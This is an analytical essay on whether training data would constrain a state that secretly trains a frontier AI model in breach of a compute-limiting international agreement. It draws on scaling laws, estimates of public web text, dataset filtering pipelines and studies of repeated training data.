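# Training Data for a Secret Frontier AI Model

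## The secret program and the data it would use

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To make one, a developer runs trillions of words of text, then many practice problems, through a computer built from thousands of specialised chips. After each batch, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. The work requires skilled people, computing power and data. Some researchers expect that much more capable models would be dangerous, and have proposed that states agree to limit this kind of training. Their proposals rely mainly on tracking the chips to check compliance. A state might sign such an agreement, hide some chips and try to train a forbidden model on them, but it would also need the data.

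### What an agreement would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a strict draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The ceiling is low enough to prohibit repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the paper's figures. Some research on better algorithms would also have to stop.

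*AI 2040: Plan A* is looser. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published this long scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models. They do so in data centres that both governments can audit, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together.

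Either deal needs a verifier to check compliance, which could be the other party or an inspectorate. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done, which for AI could include the properties of a training run. Inspectors cannot easily observe a training run from outside, but they can look for the chips it uses. As Scher and colleagues point out, AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier training takes thousands of them, and the supply chain is concentrated. An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the benchmark, costs about $40,000 according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which adds that hundreds of ordinary chips wired together are a poor substitute because of delays and memory limits. The strict draft would let nobody keep more than 16 H100-equivalents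 (computing capacity equal to 16 of these chips) outside monitored sites. Text is harder to monitor than chips because it does not come from factories and costs almost nothing to copy.

### The cheater

A state breaks such a deal by running a secret program to train a frontier model on chips it has not declared. Usually this state also has a lawful AI industry, and under Plan A it has one by design. This matters more for data than for chips, because a company's collection of text or practice problems can be in an audited building and a hidden one at the same time, while a chip cannot. The strict draft would greatly shrink the lawful industry, but the collections that companies had built before it took effect would presumably still exist.

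Plan A estimates that China could secretly keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's tracking policies. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone finds them. In one branch of the scenario, the secret program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of one percent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

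These figures depend heavily on those assumptions. A state might hide more if it had several years' warning or if the tracking effort were careless. "Unambiguous" is also a high standard, since the United States could have strong suspicions long before it had proof. The 200 million is a projection, so the absolute numbers will change with the chip industry even if the percentages are right. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, puts the untraced share at 1.5%, slightly above the top of the interval.

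Some readers doubt that a program like this would last. One, replying to the AI Futures Project's launch post, preferred a world that dismantles its chip factories and thought it over 70% likely that espionage would uncover a covert program there. The reader also believed that most chips break after about five years of use, which would hurt a program that could not replace them. The forecasters agree that someone would very likely detect a program of 500,000 H100-equivalents.

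Astral Codex Ten reports their calculation that, even undetected, the program would need more than a decade to reach the point where its AI rapidly improves itself and gives the state a decisive advantage. The argument is that computing power drives progress, and the program has very little of it compared with everyone else. The main complication is how much the program could learn from other people's algorithms, and the argument does not consider data.

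But a quarter of one percent of a very large number is still a lot. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Half a million of them, busy 40% of the time, would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days, more than a thousand times the limit in the strict draft. A program of that size could attempt a serious training run, so what it would train on matters.

### How developers train a frontier model in 2026

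Published recipes are the best evidence of what training takes. The fullest ones come from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but these developers trail the leaders. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its own model is roughly three to six months behind the best on reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not describe their data in as much detail. The sizes below are therefore a guide to the order of magnitude and may be low for the best models.

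Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model is given a passage and has to predict each next token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. The corpus behind *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, was 27 trillion tokens. A gardening page might contain the words "prune apple trees in late", and the model should then give "winter" a high probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the page already contains the answer. The effort goes into choosing pages. DeepSeek filters out templated and mass-generated web content, and the GLM-5 team used language models to score mathematical and scientific documents and kept the most educational ones.

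DeepSeek's larger model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per token for each parameter in use, pretraining it took around 10²⁵ FLOP. The hidden cluster's 500,000 H100-equivalents could in theory do that in less than a day, though in practice nobody would run the whole cluster so smoothly on one model. A program with that much computing power could do a far bigger run than DeepSeek's, and its developers might well want more text, or better text.

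The next stage is midtraining, which developers have only recently begun to describe in detail. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Nvidia researchers, gives one of the fuller accounts. Midtraining exists largely to prepare models to work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. Models are usually pretrained on 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time, but a whole software project can run to hundreds of thousands, and ordinary text contains hardly any recordings of agents at work. The Nvidia team therefore trained for up to 500 billion tokens on much longer documents. About 41% of the blend was proposed code changes from public projects, with the discussion around them, 20% was whole projects, and 10% was recorded agent sessions. Another 20% was pretraining text, repeated so that the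 model would not lose what it had learned. The rest was logs, edit histories and other long documents.

A typical midtraining item might contain a calendar program's file list and some of its code, then a user's complaint that the calendar shows the wrong month in New Zealand, and finally the change that fixed it, which the model has to predict. The amount of midtraining data varies by developer, with 100 billion tokens in *Olmo 3* (2025), 1.2 trillion in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) and 1.55 trillion over three steps in *GLM-5*. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes two midtraining phases, with agent sessions only in the second.

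Volume is a poor guide to what helps, though. In a smaller test, Singhal and colleagues midtrained one model for 100 billion tokens with the agent sessions and once without them, then put both versions through identical fine-tuning. Without the sessions, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose by 0.8 points over a model that had skipped midtraining. With them it rose by 3.8. Other models had produced those sessions. This is one experiment on a fairly small model, but it suggests that a tenth of the data, and a synthetic tenth at that, did most of the work. (Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote.)

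Everything after this is post-training, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training a model on questions paired with responses so that it learns to produce the responses. One item could pair a request to find out why a program fails its tests with a good answer, which would include a reasoning trace (the written intermediate steps), the commands the agent ran and the corrected line of code. Models now write most of this material. The GLM-5 team, for instance, had models attempt a problem repeatedly and kept the good attempts.

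Published sizes for this stage vary widely. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) used about 100,000 recorded sessions averaging 45,000 tokens, or about 4.5 billion tokens in all. Singhal and colleagues used 100 billion and found that the benefit had nearly levelled off, while the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* gives 660 billion. Part of the spread is probably due to developers defining the boundary between midtraining and fine-tuning differently. More data is not reliably better, since a very long fine-tuning stage can reduce what the model gains from the next stage.

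That stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer supplies only the questions. The model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For much of this work, data is better counted in graded tasks than in tokens. A graded task, which the industry calls an "RL environment", is a problem with a setting to work in and an automatic check of the result. It might be a copy of a real software project from just before someone fixed a bug, with the bug report as the instruction and a set of tests as the check. *GLM-5* reports more than 10,000 environments drawn from real software engineering, plus tasks in searching the web and using a command line. The training also used mathematics and science problems, some from open collections and some that the team developed with outside vendors. In the reasoning part of this training, the model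 made 32 attempts at each problem, so a modest number of tasks produced a very large amount of text.

Much useful work, such as writing a letter of condolence, can't be checked automatically. For this kind of work, developers used to need a great many preference labels, which are people's judgements of which of two model answers is better. DeepSeek now has a model grade such answers against written criteria, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that a minimal set of human annotations was enough. The GLM-5 team still uses answers written by human experts, because models that learn only from other models' writing tend to become wordy and formulaic.

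DeepSeek finishes training with distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It first trains specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single student to match them all. These teachers are DeepSeek's own, but a student can also learn from someone else's model.

The amount of data falls from tens of trillions of tokens in pretraining to some tens of thousands of tasks in reinforcement learning, while the work needed for each item rises. The gardening page was already on the web, whereas a person or a model has to build each graded task, make sure it has a solution, and confirm that the check rejects wrong answers.

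### Three questions about each kind of data

For a secret program, "enough data" means several things, and a state could have enough in one sense but not in another. Three questions help to distinguish these senses.

Whether the program can get the data depends largely on what the state's lawful companies already hold, and on whether the material is public, can be bought, or has to be made from scratch.

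Getting training data takes money, skilled people and time. A state that can hide half a million AI chips has money, but skilled people and time may be scarcer. Data that the program's own models write also takes computing power, because the hidden chips have less time to train on the text if they spend time producing it.

Acquiring training data could expose the program. Collecting web pages, hiring experts and querying a foreign company's model can all leave evidence that a verifier might find. This evidence is less conclusive when the state has a lawful AI industry, because an order for ten thousand graded tasks looks much the same whether the buyer intends to train a permitted model or a forbidden one.

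## What it means for data to bind a cheater

An input binds a program if having more of it, with everything else unchanged, would noticeably raise what the program can achieve. If a program given ten times as much of some kind of data would produce about as good a model after the same hundred days on the same chips, that data was not binding, even if the program had very little of it. "Noticeably" is a matter of judgement, but one way to measure the improvement is to estimate how much extra computing power would have achieved the same result. Extra data hardly matters if it helps only as much as 5% more chips would, but it matters a great deal if it helps as much as having five times as many.

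Researchers have studied the extreme case, in which data is the only constraint. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes a fixed number of distinct tokens and unlimited compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used 200 million tokens and tested the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model. A model with 300 million parameters improved with repetition for a while and then got worse. Even after careful tuning, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. In that setting, more chips would not have helped without a better recipe.

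Some researchers expect the whole field to end up in that position. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data the true limiting factor, on the grounds that compute grows exponentially and is effectively unbounded. But under an agreement that tracks chips, that premise doesn't hold for anyone who has to hide them. A secret program's scarcest resource is probably its hidden chips, so it starts far from the extreme case.

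A state can spend a lot of money and time on data without the data binding it. If it ends up with as many graded tasks as its model can learn from, the finished model is no worse. The data becomes a limit only when the program runs out of a resource it needs to get more, which is more likely to be skilled staff or chip time than money.

Acquiring data can also expose a program even when the data doesn't bind. A program might query a foreign company's model millions of times, get caught, and still have gained almost nothing that it couldn't have produced at home. But if it avoids a useful source for fear of discovery, the missing data may well bind. Cutting off a supply slows the program only if the data binds, though a verifier can benefit from watching the supply either way.

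### Stocks and flows

Some data is a stock, which a program can copy once and keep. The web pages, code and books that a company gathered in 2026 will still be there in 2030, because training on them does not use them up. An agreement can do little about a stock that predates it. A verifier would have to find traces of copying that happened once, perhaps years earlier, when it was legal.

Other data is a flow, which has to keep arriving to be useful. Text about recent events is a clear example. People's judgements of a model's answers are partly a flow too, since judgements of last year's model concern mistakes that the new one may no longer make. A verifier has repeated chances to notice a flow, and the flow can stop.

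Most stocks also age, so the distinction is one of degree. A model trained on a collection that stops in 2028 will learn old chemistry well but new programming tools badly. Bulk text probably ages slowly. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* cites statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as evidence that web data grows roughly linearly. If so, new pages make up a smaller share of the total each year, and a program that stopped collecting on the day of the agreement would lose little at first.

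### The argument that data binds

Anyone who thinks that a lack of data would hold the program back has to defend three claims about the same kind of data, K:

1. The capability that the program wants requires K, in some minimum amount.
2. The program has less than that amount, and no workable substitute.
3. The program cannot get the rest, or cannot get it without exposing itself.

If all three are true, the shortage of K either stops the program short of its goal or gives it away.

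The claim that the capability requires K fails if someone has already built a comparable model without K, or with much less of it. DeepSeek reports that it needed only a minimal set of human annotations, which is evidence against any argument that relies on huge numbers of preference labels. This evidence is imperfect, because having fewer labels might partly explain why DeepSeek trails the leaders.

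An inventory of the data the state's lawful companies hold could show that the program already has enough K. A successful experiment with synthetic data or distillation could show that it has a substitute. The substitute can be worse than K per token, as long as the program can use it to reach the same capability with the compute it has. If reaching that capability would take more compute, K still binds.

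The claim about acquisition fails if the program could get K through an ordinary transaction, or if acquiring K would leave evidence too ambiguous for a verifier to act on. The terms of the agreement matter as much as the data. The strict draft leaves few lawful buyers, so a purchase that would look ordinary under Plan A would stand out.

This argument must be about the same K throughout, though it is easy to switch from one to another. It is clear that web text is necessary, expert judgement is scarce, and harvesting a foreign model's outputs is risky, but these facts about different kinds of data do not show that any one of them binds. Having plenty of one kind also does not help the program much if it lacks another that it needs.

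### How much text a training run needs

For pretraining text, the minimum amount in the argument depends on how much compute the program has. The standard first approximation comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

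L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the finished model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are constants that researchers estimate from the experiments. E stands for the part of language no model could predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains the other two terms as the loss added when the model is too small to represent all the patterns in language and the loss added when there is too little text to learn them from.

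A developer can reduce a model's loss by making the model larger or training it on more text, but both use compute. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens uses C = 6ND operations. If C is fixed, a larger model leaves less compute for text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter (D = 20N). They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat Gopher, an earlier model four times its size that had used the same compute on about a fifth of the text.

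Putting D = 20N into the formula for compute gives C = 120N². The hidden cluster in Plan A could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days, which corresponds to roughly 3.8 trillion parameters and 76 trillion tokens. The token count falls between two projections by Hoffmann and colleagues, 21.2 trillion tokens for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 216.2 trillion for one of 1.30 × 10²⁸. It is 2.3 times the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for the larger V4 model.

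Later researchers have corrected the rule's constants but have not overturned it. One of the three methods in the original paper implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which would raise the program's requirement to 142 trillion tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the higher figure mainly to fitting software that stopped too early, and their own fit gives around 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original paper was also ambiguous about its models' parameter counts, with differences of up to 15.2%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. The ratio does depend on the training text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that better data lowers it.

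The 76 trillion figure is extrapolated from much smaller runs, though the square-root relationship behind it has held over a wide range. Chinchilla used about 1/3,000 of the compute the hidden cluster could provide in a hundred days.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much a shortage of data would hurt the program. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the constants as E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. If the program has only 33 trillion tokens and reads each once, it can put the compute it saves into a larger model, of about 8.7 trillion parameters. The predicted loss is then about what a run at 20 tokens per parameter would reach with 15% less compute, which is barely binding by the test at the start of this section. If the program had only a tenth of the 76 trillion tokens, the effect would be like losing nearly four fifths of its compute, which is clearly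 binding. The formula doesn't account for the compute needed to run the finished model, which would be 2.3 times as high in the 33-trillion case because the model is larger.

The program could also train on its text more than once, which the formula does not account for. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models for up to 16 passes over the same text and compared them with models trained only on fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. At around 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeats fell to half after about five passes. Training on 33 trillion tokens 2.3 times would therefore be almost as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, if a result from models with at most 361 million parameters carries over to one with trillions. Whether it does is very uncertain, but 2.3 passes is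 well below the five at which the average value halved.

### Sparse models and overtraining

Two common practices raise the number of tokens. The first is building sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Many developers now do this. Compute depends on the parameters in use, so it is better to use fewer of them per token and train on more text. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model with 32 experts does best with 2.6 times as many tokens as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1.5 times as many at 10²². Because the gap narrows between those budgets, these figures are a poor guide to its size at 10²⁷. The finding that sparse models do best with more tokens looks solid, though. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also finds that greater sparsity lowers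 the best number of parameters in use, at all five compute budgets it covers.

Developers also overtrain, giving a model more text than would be best for the training budget alone, because a finished model costs money to run. Ludziejewski and colleagues count two operations per parameter in use for every token the model processes after training, so a developer who expects to serve trillions of tokens saves a lot by making the model smaller and training it for longer. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens for 49 billion parameters in use come to about 670 tokens per parameter, more than thirty times the ratio of 20.

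The table applies each recipe to the same 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The sparse row assumes the smaller of the two increases, a factor of 1.5.

| Recipe | Parameters in use | Tokens | Passes over 33 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 3.8 trillion | 76 trillion | 2.3 |
| Sparse model with 1.5 times the tokens | 2.5 trillion | 114 trillion | 3.5 |
| 670 tokens per parameter, as in DeepSeek-V4 | 0.65 trillion | 440 trillion | 13 |

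Thirteen passes is a lot of repetition, even for a heavily trained model. Chai and Xiong found that such models tolerate more repetition, but even at 300 tokens per parameter, the value of repeated text halved after about ten passes. A program that copied DeepSeek's ratio with a corpus of DeepSeek's size would therefore be constrained by the shortage of text.

A secret program would not have to copy that ratio, because it has no paying customers to serve, which is the main commercial reason for overtraining. But it would presumably want many copies of the model to do research, and reinforcement learning also requires the model to write a lot of text. The sensible choice is probably somewhere between the top and bottom rows, depending on how the program divides its chips between training the model and using it.

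### Why a large lawful developer runs short first

Since C = 120N² and D = 20N, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. A lawful run 200 times larger than the secret one would need only about 14 times as much text, or roughly 1,070 trillion tokens. It would still have to make more than thirty passes over a corpus of DeepSeek's size, compared with 2.3 for the secret program.

Both developers can hold much the same public text, so if it runs short, the large lawful developer will run out first. This weakens the case for relying on scarce text to restrain a cheater. Under an agreement that leaves the secret program a fraction of a percent of the world's chips, a general shortage of text would tend to narrow the gap between it and the lawful frontier.

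The 20-to-1 rule treats all tokens as interchangeable, so it cannot show that a collection of 76 trillion tokens has almost nothing on a subject important to the program. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English as acutely scarce. The rule also covers only pretraining. It does not give the number of graded tasks or human judgements a model needs, and the comparison between small and large programs could be different for those.

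### Whether anyone could govern data

Whether data binds a cheater is a separate question from whether a verifier could watch or withhold it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the inputs to AI on four properties that make an input easier to govern: detectability (how easily outsiders can notice large-scale use), excludability (how easily someone can keep others from using it), quantifiability (how easily anyone can measure it) and the concentration of its supply chain.

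| Property | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low |

The medium score for excludability covers two different cases. Sastry and colleagues write that owners can keep data private before publication, but that published data has low excludability because anyone with a copy can keep sharing it after the original is gone. Contracts, copyright and criminal law offer some protection, but it is weak across borders and would be weaker still against a state that was already breaking a treaty.

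These ratings, from early 2024, put all data in one category, which suits bulk text better than some other kinds. Sastry and colleagues themselves mention a data-labelling industry worth about $5 billion in 2023, much of it employing people in poorer countries. Labelling companies have staff and invoices, which makes them easier to notice than a copy of a web archive.

People who want to govern data usually have narrower collections in mind. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules based on a model's size or training compute miss small models that become dangerous when given the right information. In one of its examples, a model with 170 million parameters outscored one with 3 billion at picking out objects in images, a task with uses in military targeting. The paper counts any input to a model as data, including documents that a user supplies after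 training. Its main concern is sensitive material such as classified or personal records.

Gupta and colleagues have their own version of binding. They suggest that a model is at first "parameter-bound", gaining most from greater size while it learns to produce well-formed output, and later "data-bound", gaining most from better content. They present this as a hypothesis, but it makes the requirement for K plausible when K is narrow. They point out that even an enormous model trained only on Shakespeare might never reason about designing chemical weapons. They accept that they would need to revisit their case if models could learn general knowledge from very little data.

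Control of that sort is weak against a secret program because the laws that protect classified or medical records belong to the state that holds them, and here that state is the cheater. Those laws would help only with records held by other countries.

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) come closer to a verifier's problem in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They treat scarce data and dangerous datasets as possible points of control, and propose that data vendors verify their customers' identities and that companies report on the datasets they use. They concede that data is easy to copy and hide, and that synthetic data threatens the whole approach. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy add that synthetic data could undermine compute governance too.

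In part of their case, Hausenloy and colleagues overstate how scarce data will become. They assume that the data needed grows approximately linearly with compute, citing Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that it grows with the square root of compute. On the linear assumption, the lawful run, with 200 times the compute, would need 200 times the text, and shortages would arrive much sooner than the evidence suggests.

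The proposals for vendors still hold after this correction, because they concern data that people sell, and much of that is an ongoing flow. A foreign vendor that checks its customers might notice a strange order for specialised tasks and could refuse the next one. It can do nothing about a web archive that a company copied before the agreement, the kind of data that best fits the low scores from Sastry and colleagues.

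## Public web text

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a web archive built by an American nonprofit of the same name. Entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit in 2007 so that researchers without a search engine's resources could study the web. It says it has about 18 staff and gets most of its money from Elbaz's family foundation. About once a month, its crawler follows links across the web and saves copies of more than two billion pages. The archive is now larger than 10 petabytes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stores it for free and puts the count at over 300 billion pages, though many are repeat captures of the same page.

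Anyone can download all or part of Common Crawl's archive for free, and Common Crawl keeps copies on academic cloud platforms around the world. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) announced a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, or 360 TiB (about 400 terabytes). Most of that is the code that makes pages display. The extracted text compresses to 5.84 TiB, which would fit on one large hard drive. At ten gigabits a second, a modest speed for a data centre, copying the entire archive of all crawls would take a little over three months.

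A state with its own AI companies would rarely need to do even that, because those companies probably have copies already. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. Because the archive has so many lawful users, a copy on a state's servers is only weak evidence that the state is training a secret model.

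### From a crawl to training text

A raw crawl is full of spam, menus and duplicates, so developers throw most of it away. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, describes its process in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*. The institute began with 104 crawls from before 2025, containing 252.6 billion pages, and used software to extract the text from the page code.

The team then applied rough filters to remove pages from blocked sites, very short or very long pages, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. They also used a small classifier to predict each page's language and kept only those classified as English. Together, these filters removed 84.6% of the pages.

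The team then removed duplicates in three passes. The first deleted exact copies. The second deleted near-copies, such as the same news article under two different headers, and kept the most recent version. The third deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as cookie notices, from the remaining pages. It removed few whole pages but 14% of the text.

Finally, one classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics and another scored their quality. The team trained the quality classifier on examples of good text, including plain-language explanations and conversations with chatbots, and used a sample of ordinary web pages as the bad examples. Within each topic, the team could then discard the worst pages and repeat the best ones up to seven times.

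| Step | Pages left | Share kept at this step | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | – | 100% |
| Rough filters and language identification | 38.8 billion | 15% | 15% |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 33% | 5.1% |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 77% | 3.9% |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 99% | 3.8% |
| Choosing pages for the final mix | 3.15 billion | 32% | 1.2% |

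The 9.7 billion pages came to about 8 trillion tokens, and the pages in the final mix supplied 4.5 trillion, counting repeats.

The web holds more usable text than a survival rate of 1.2% suggests. Some of the removed text was copies, whose deletion loses no information, and much of the rest was removed only because it was not in English. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied common filters separately to a sample of the archive, and the English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier dataset from the Allen Institute, lost 61.69% of its web text by size at the same step. A secret program would presumably keep text in its own language and several others, so the archive could give it well over Olmo 3's 8 trillion tokens.

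Filtering the text is not especially difficult either. The Allen Institute has published its deduplication software and its classifiers, which are simple enough to run on ordinary processors. The work would take engineers some months but need little or no time on the hidden chips.

### Finished datasets

A program could skip most of this work by downloading text that someone else has filtered. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, is the largest of the well-known open datasets. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) gives its size as 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. FineWeb-Edu, a stricter selection of educational pages from FineWeb, has 1.3 trillion.

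Researchers compare datasets by training identical models on each and testing the models, often on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of about 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion of those tokens scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train, scored 66%.

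Strict filtering leaves little text for a long training run. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard 90% of the data, which makes them a poor fit for runs of 15 trillion tokens. Their own dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion written by a model. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, the full dataset matches DCLM on MMLU and has four times as many distinct human-written tokens, while its highest-quality part beats DCLM by 5.6 points.

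Newer datasets are still improving on older ones. *GneissWeb* (Gohari, 2026) reports an average score 2.73 points higher than FineWeb's across 11 tests. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) offers about 2 trillion tokens that are out of copyright or openly licensed, though a state in breach of a treaty would be unlikely to care about copyright.

Adding these sizes together would overstate the total, because most of the datasets are selections from the same archive. In the worked example, the optimal number of tokens for a hundred days of training on 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents is 76 trillion. FineWeb alone would supply about a fifth of them.

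### How much public text exists

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), a project of the research group Epoch, which later updated it with figures for 2024. They estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They used Common Crawl data to estimate the average plain text on a page at about 7,000 bytes, and assumed about four bytes per token. Combining these figures and their uncertainties gave a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

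That interval is wide mostly because the number of pages is uncertain. As a check, the researchers also estimated how much text internet users have produced over the years. The total, 3,100 trillion tokens, includes private messages and closed platforms, so they treat it as an upper bound.

They then adjusted their estimate for filtering and repetition. Filtering experiments suggested that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models noticeably worse. Other experiments suggested that training on the same text several times could be as useful as training once on three to five times as much text. After these adjustments, the effective stock was about 400 trillion tokens.

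Villalobos and colleagues forecast when developers would use the entire stock of public text by projecting the size of training datasets in two ways, weighted equally. One projection continued the historical trend, in which datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. The other was based on the best dataset size for the compute developers were likely to have. Training datasets would most likely reach the size of the stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Heavy overtraining would bring the date forward by a year or two.

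The early end of that range now looks too early, at least on public evidence. The researchers took roughly 10 trillion tokens as typical of the largest datasets in 2024. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought that to about 58 trillion in 2026, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4, and the corpus for GLM-5 was 27 trillion. The leading American companies may use much more. Developers have also learned to get more training data from the text they have by having models rewrite it, which eases the shortage without enlarging the stock. The estimate of the stock has held up better, or at least nobody has replaced it. Mohri and colleagues still use it for their figure of 200 to 500 trillion tokens available on the internet.

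The forecast date applies to developers whose compute keeps growing. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to run out when training runs reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around thirty times what the hidden cluster could do in a hundred days. If the secret program can't add chips, its training runs could still be well below that size in 2032.

The 76 trillion tokens of public web text are about 15% of the central estimate for the indexed web, within the share developers can use. But the program would not have a copy of everything Google has indexed, so Common Crawl is a safer basis. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it holds 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of that is usable, the program would have 13 to 52 trillion tokens of decent web text. The totals that DeepSeek and the GLM-5 team report for their whole corpora fall in that range. The program would have to train on this text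 between 1.5 and 6 times to reach 76 trillion tokens.

Paying people to write the rest would cost too much, and the workforce would be too large to hide. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Training on the same text again

A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it, and its predictions on new text stop improving or get worse. For years, developers avoided this problem, called overfitting, by using each page once.

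*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of repeating training data by training about 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. When the largest model made four passes over 44 billion tokens, its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than after a single pass over 178 billion. Further passes helped less and less, and the benefit faded quickly after about 16.

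They summarised the results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant that they estimated experimentally to be about 15. When R is small, a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of about 16 times U.

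According to the formula, if a program has 33 trillion distinct tokens, training on 76 trillion tokens is equivalent to training on about 74 trillion fresh ones. With only 13 trillion distinct tokens, the bottom of the range for Common Crawl, the same run would be equivalent to about 67 trillion. By the scaling law in the previous section, that is roughly as bad as losing 12% of the program's compute, so web text would barely limit the program even at the low estimate.

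The formula is too optimistic about high numbers of passes because it implies that more repetition can never hurt. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that it underestimates the loss of models that overfit. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the same danger, in which continued training undoes earlier progress. The result for a few passes still holds, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) gives four as the number of passes that is close to lossless.

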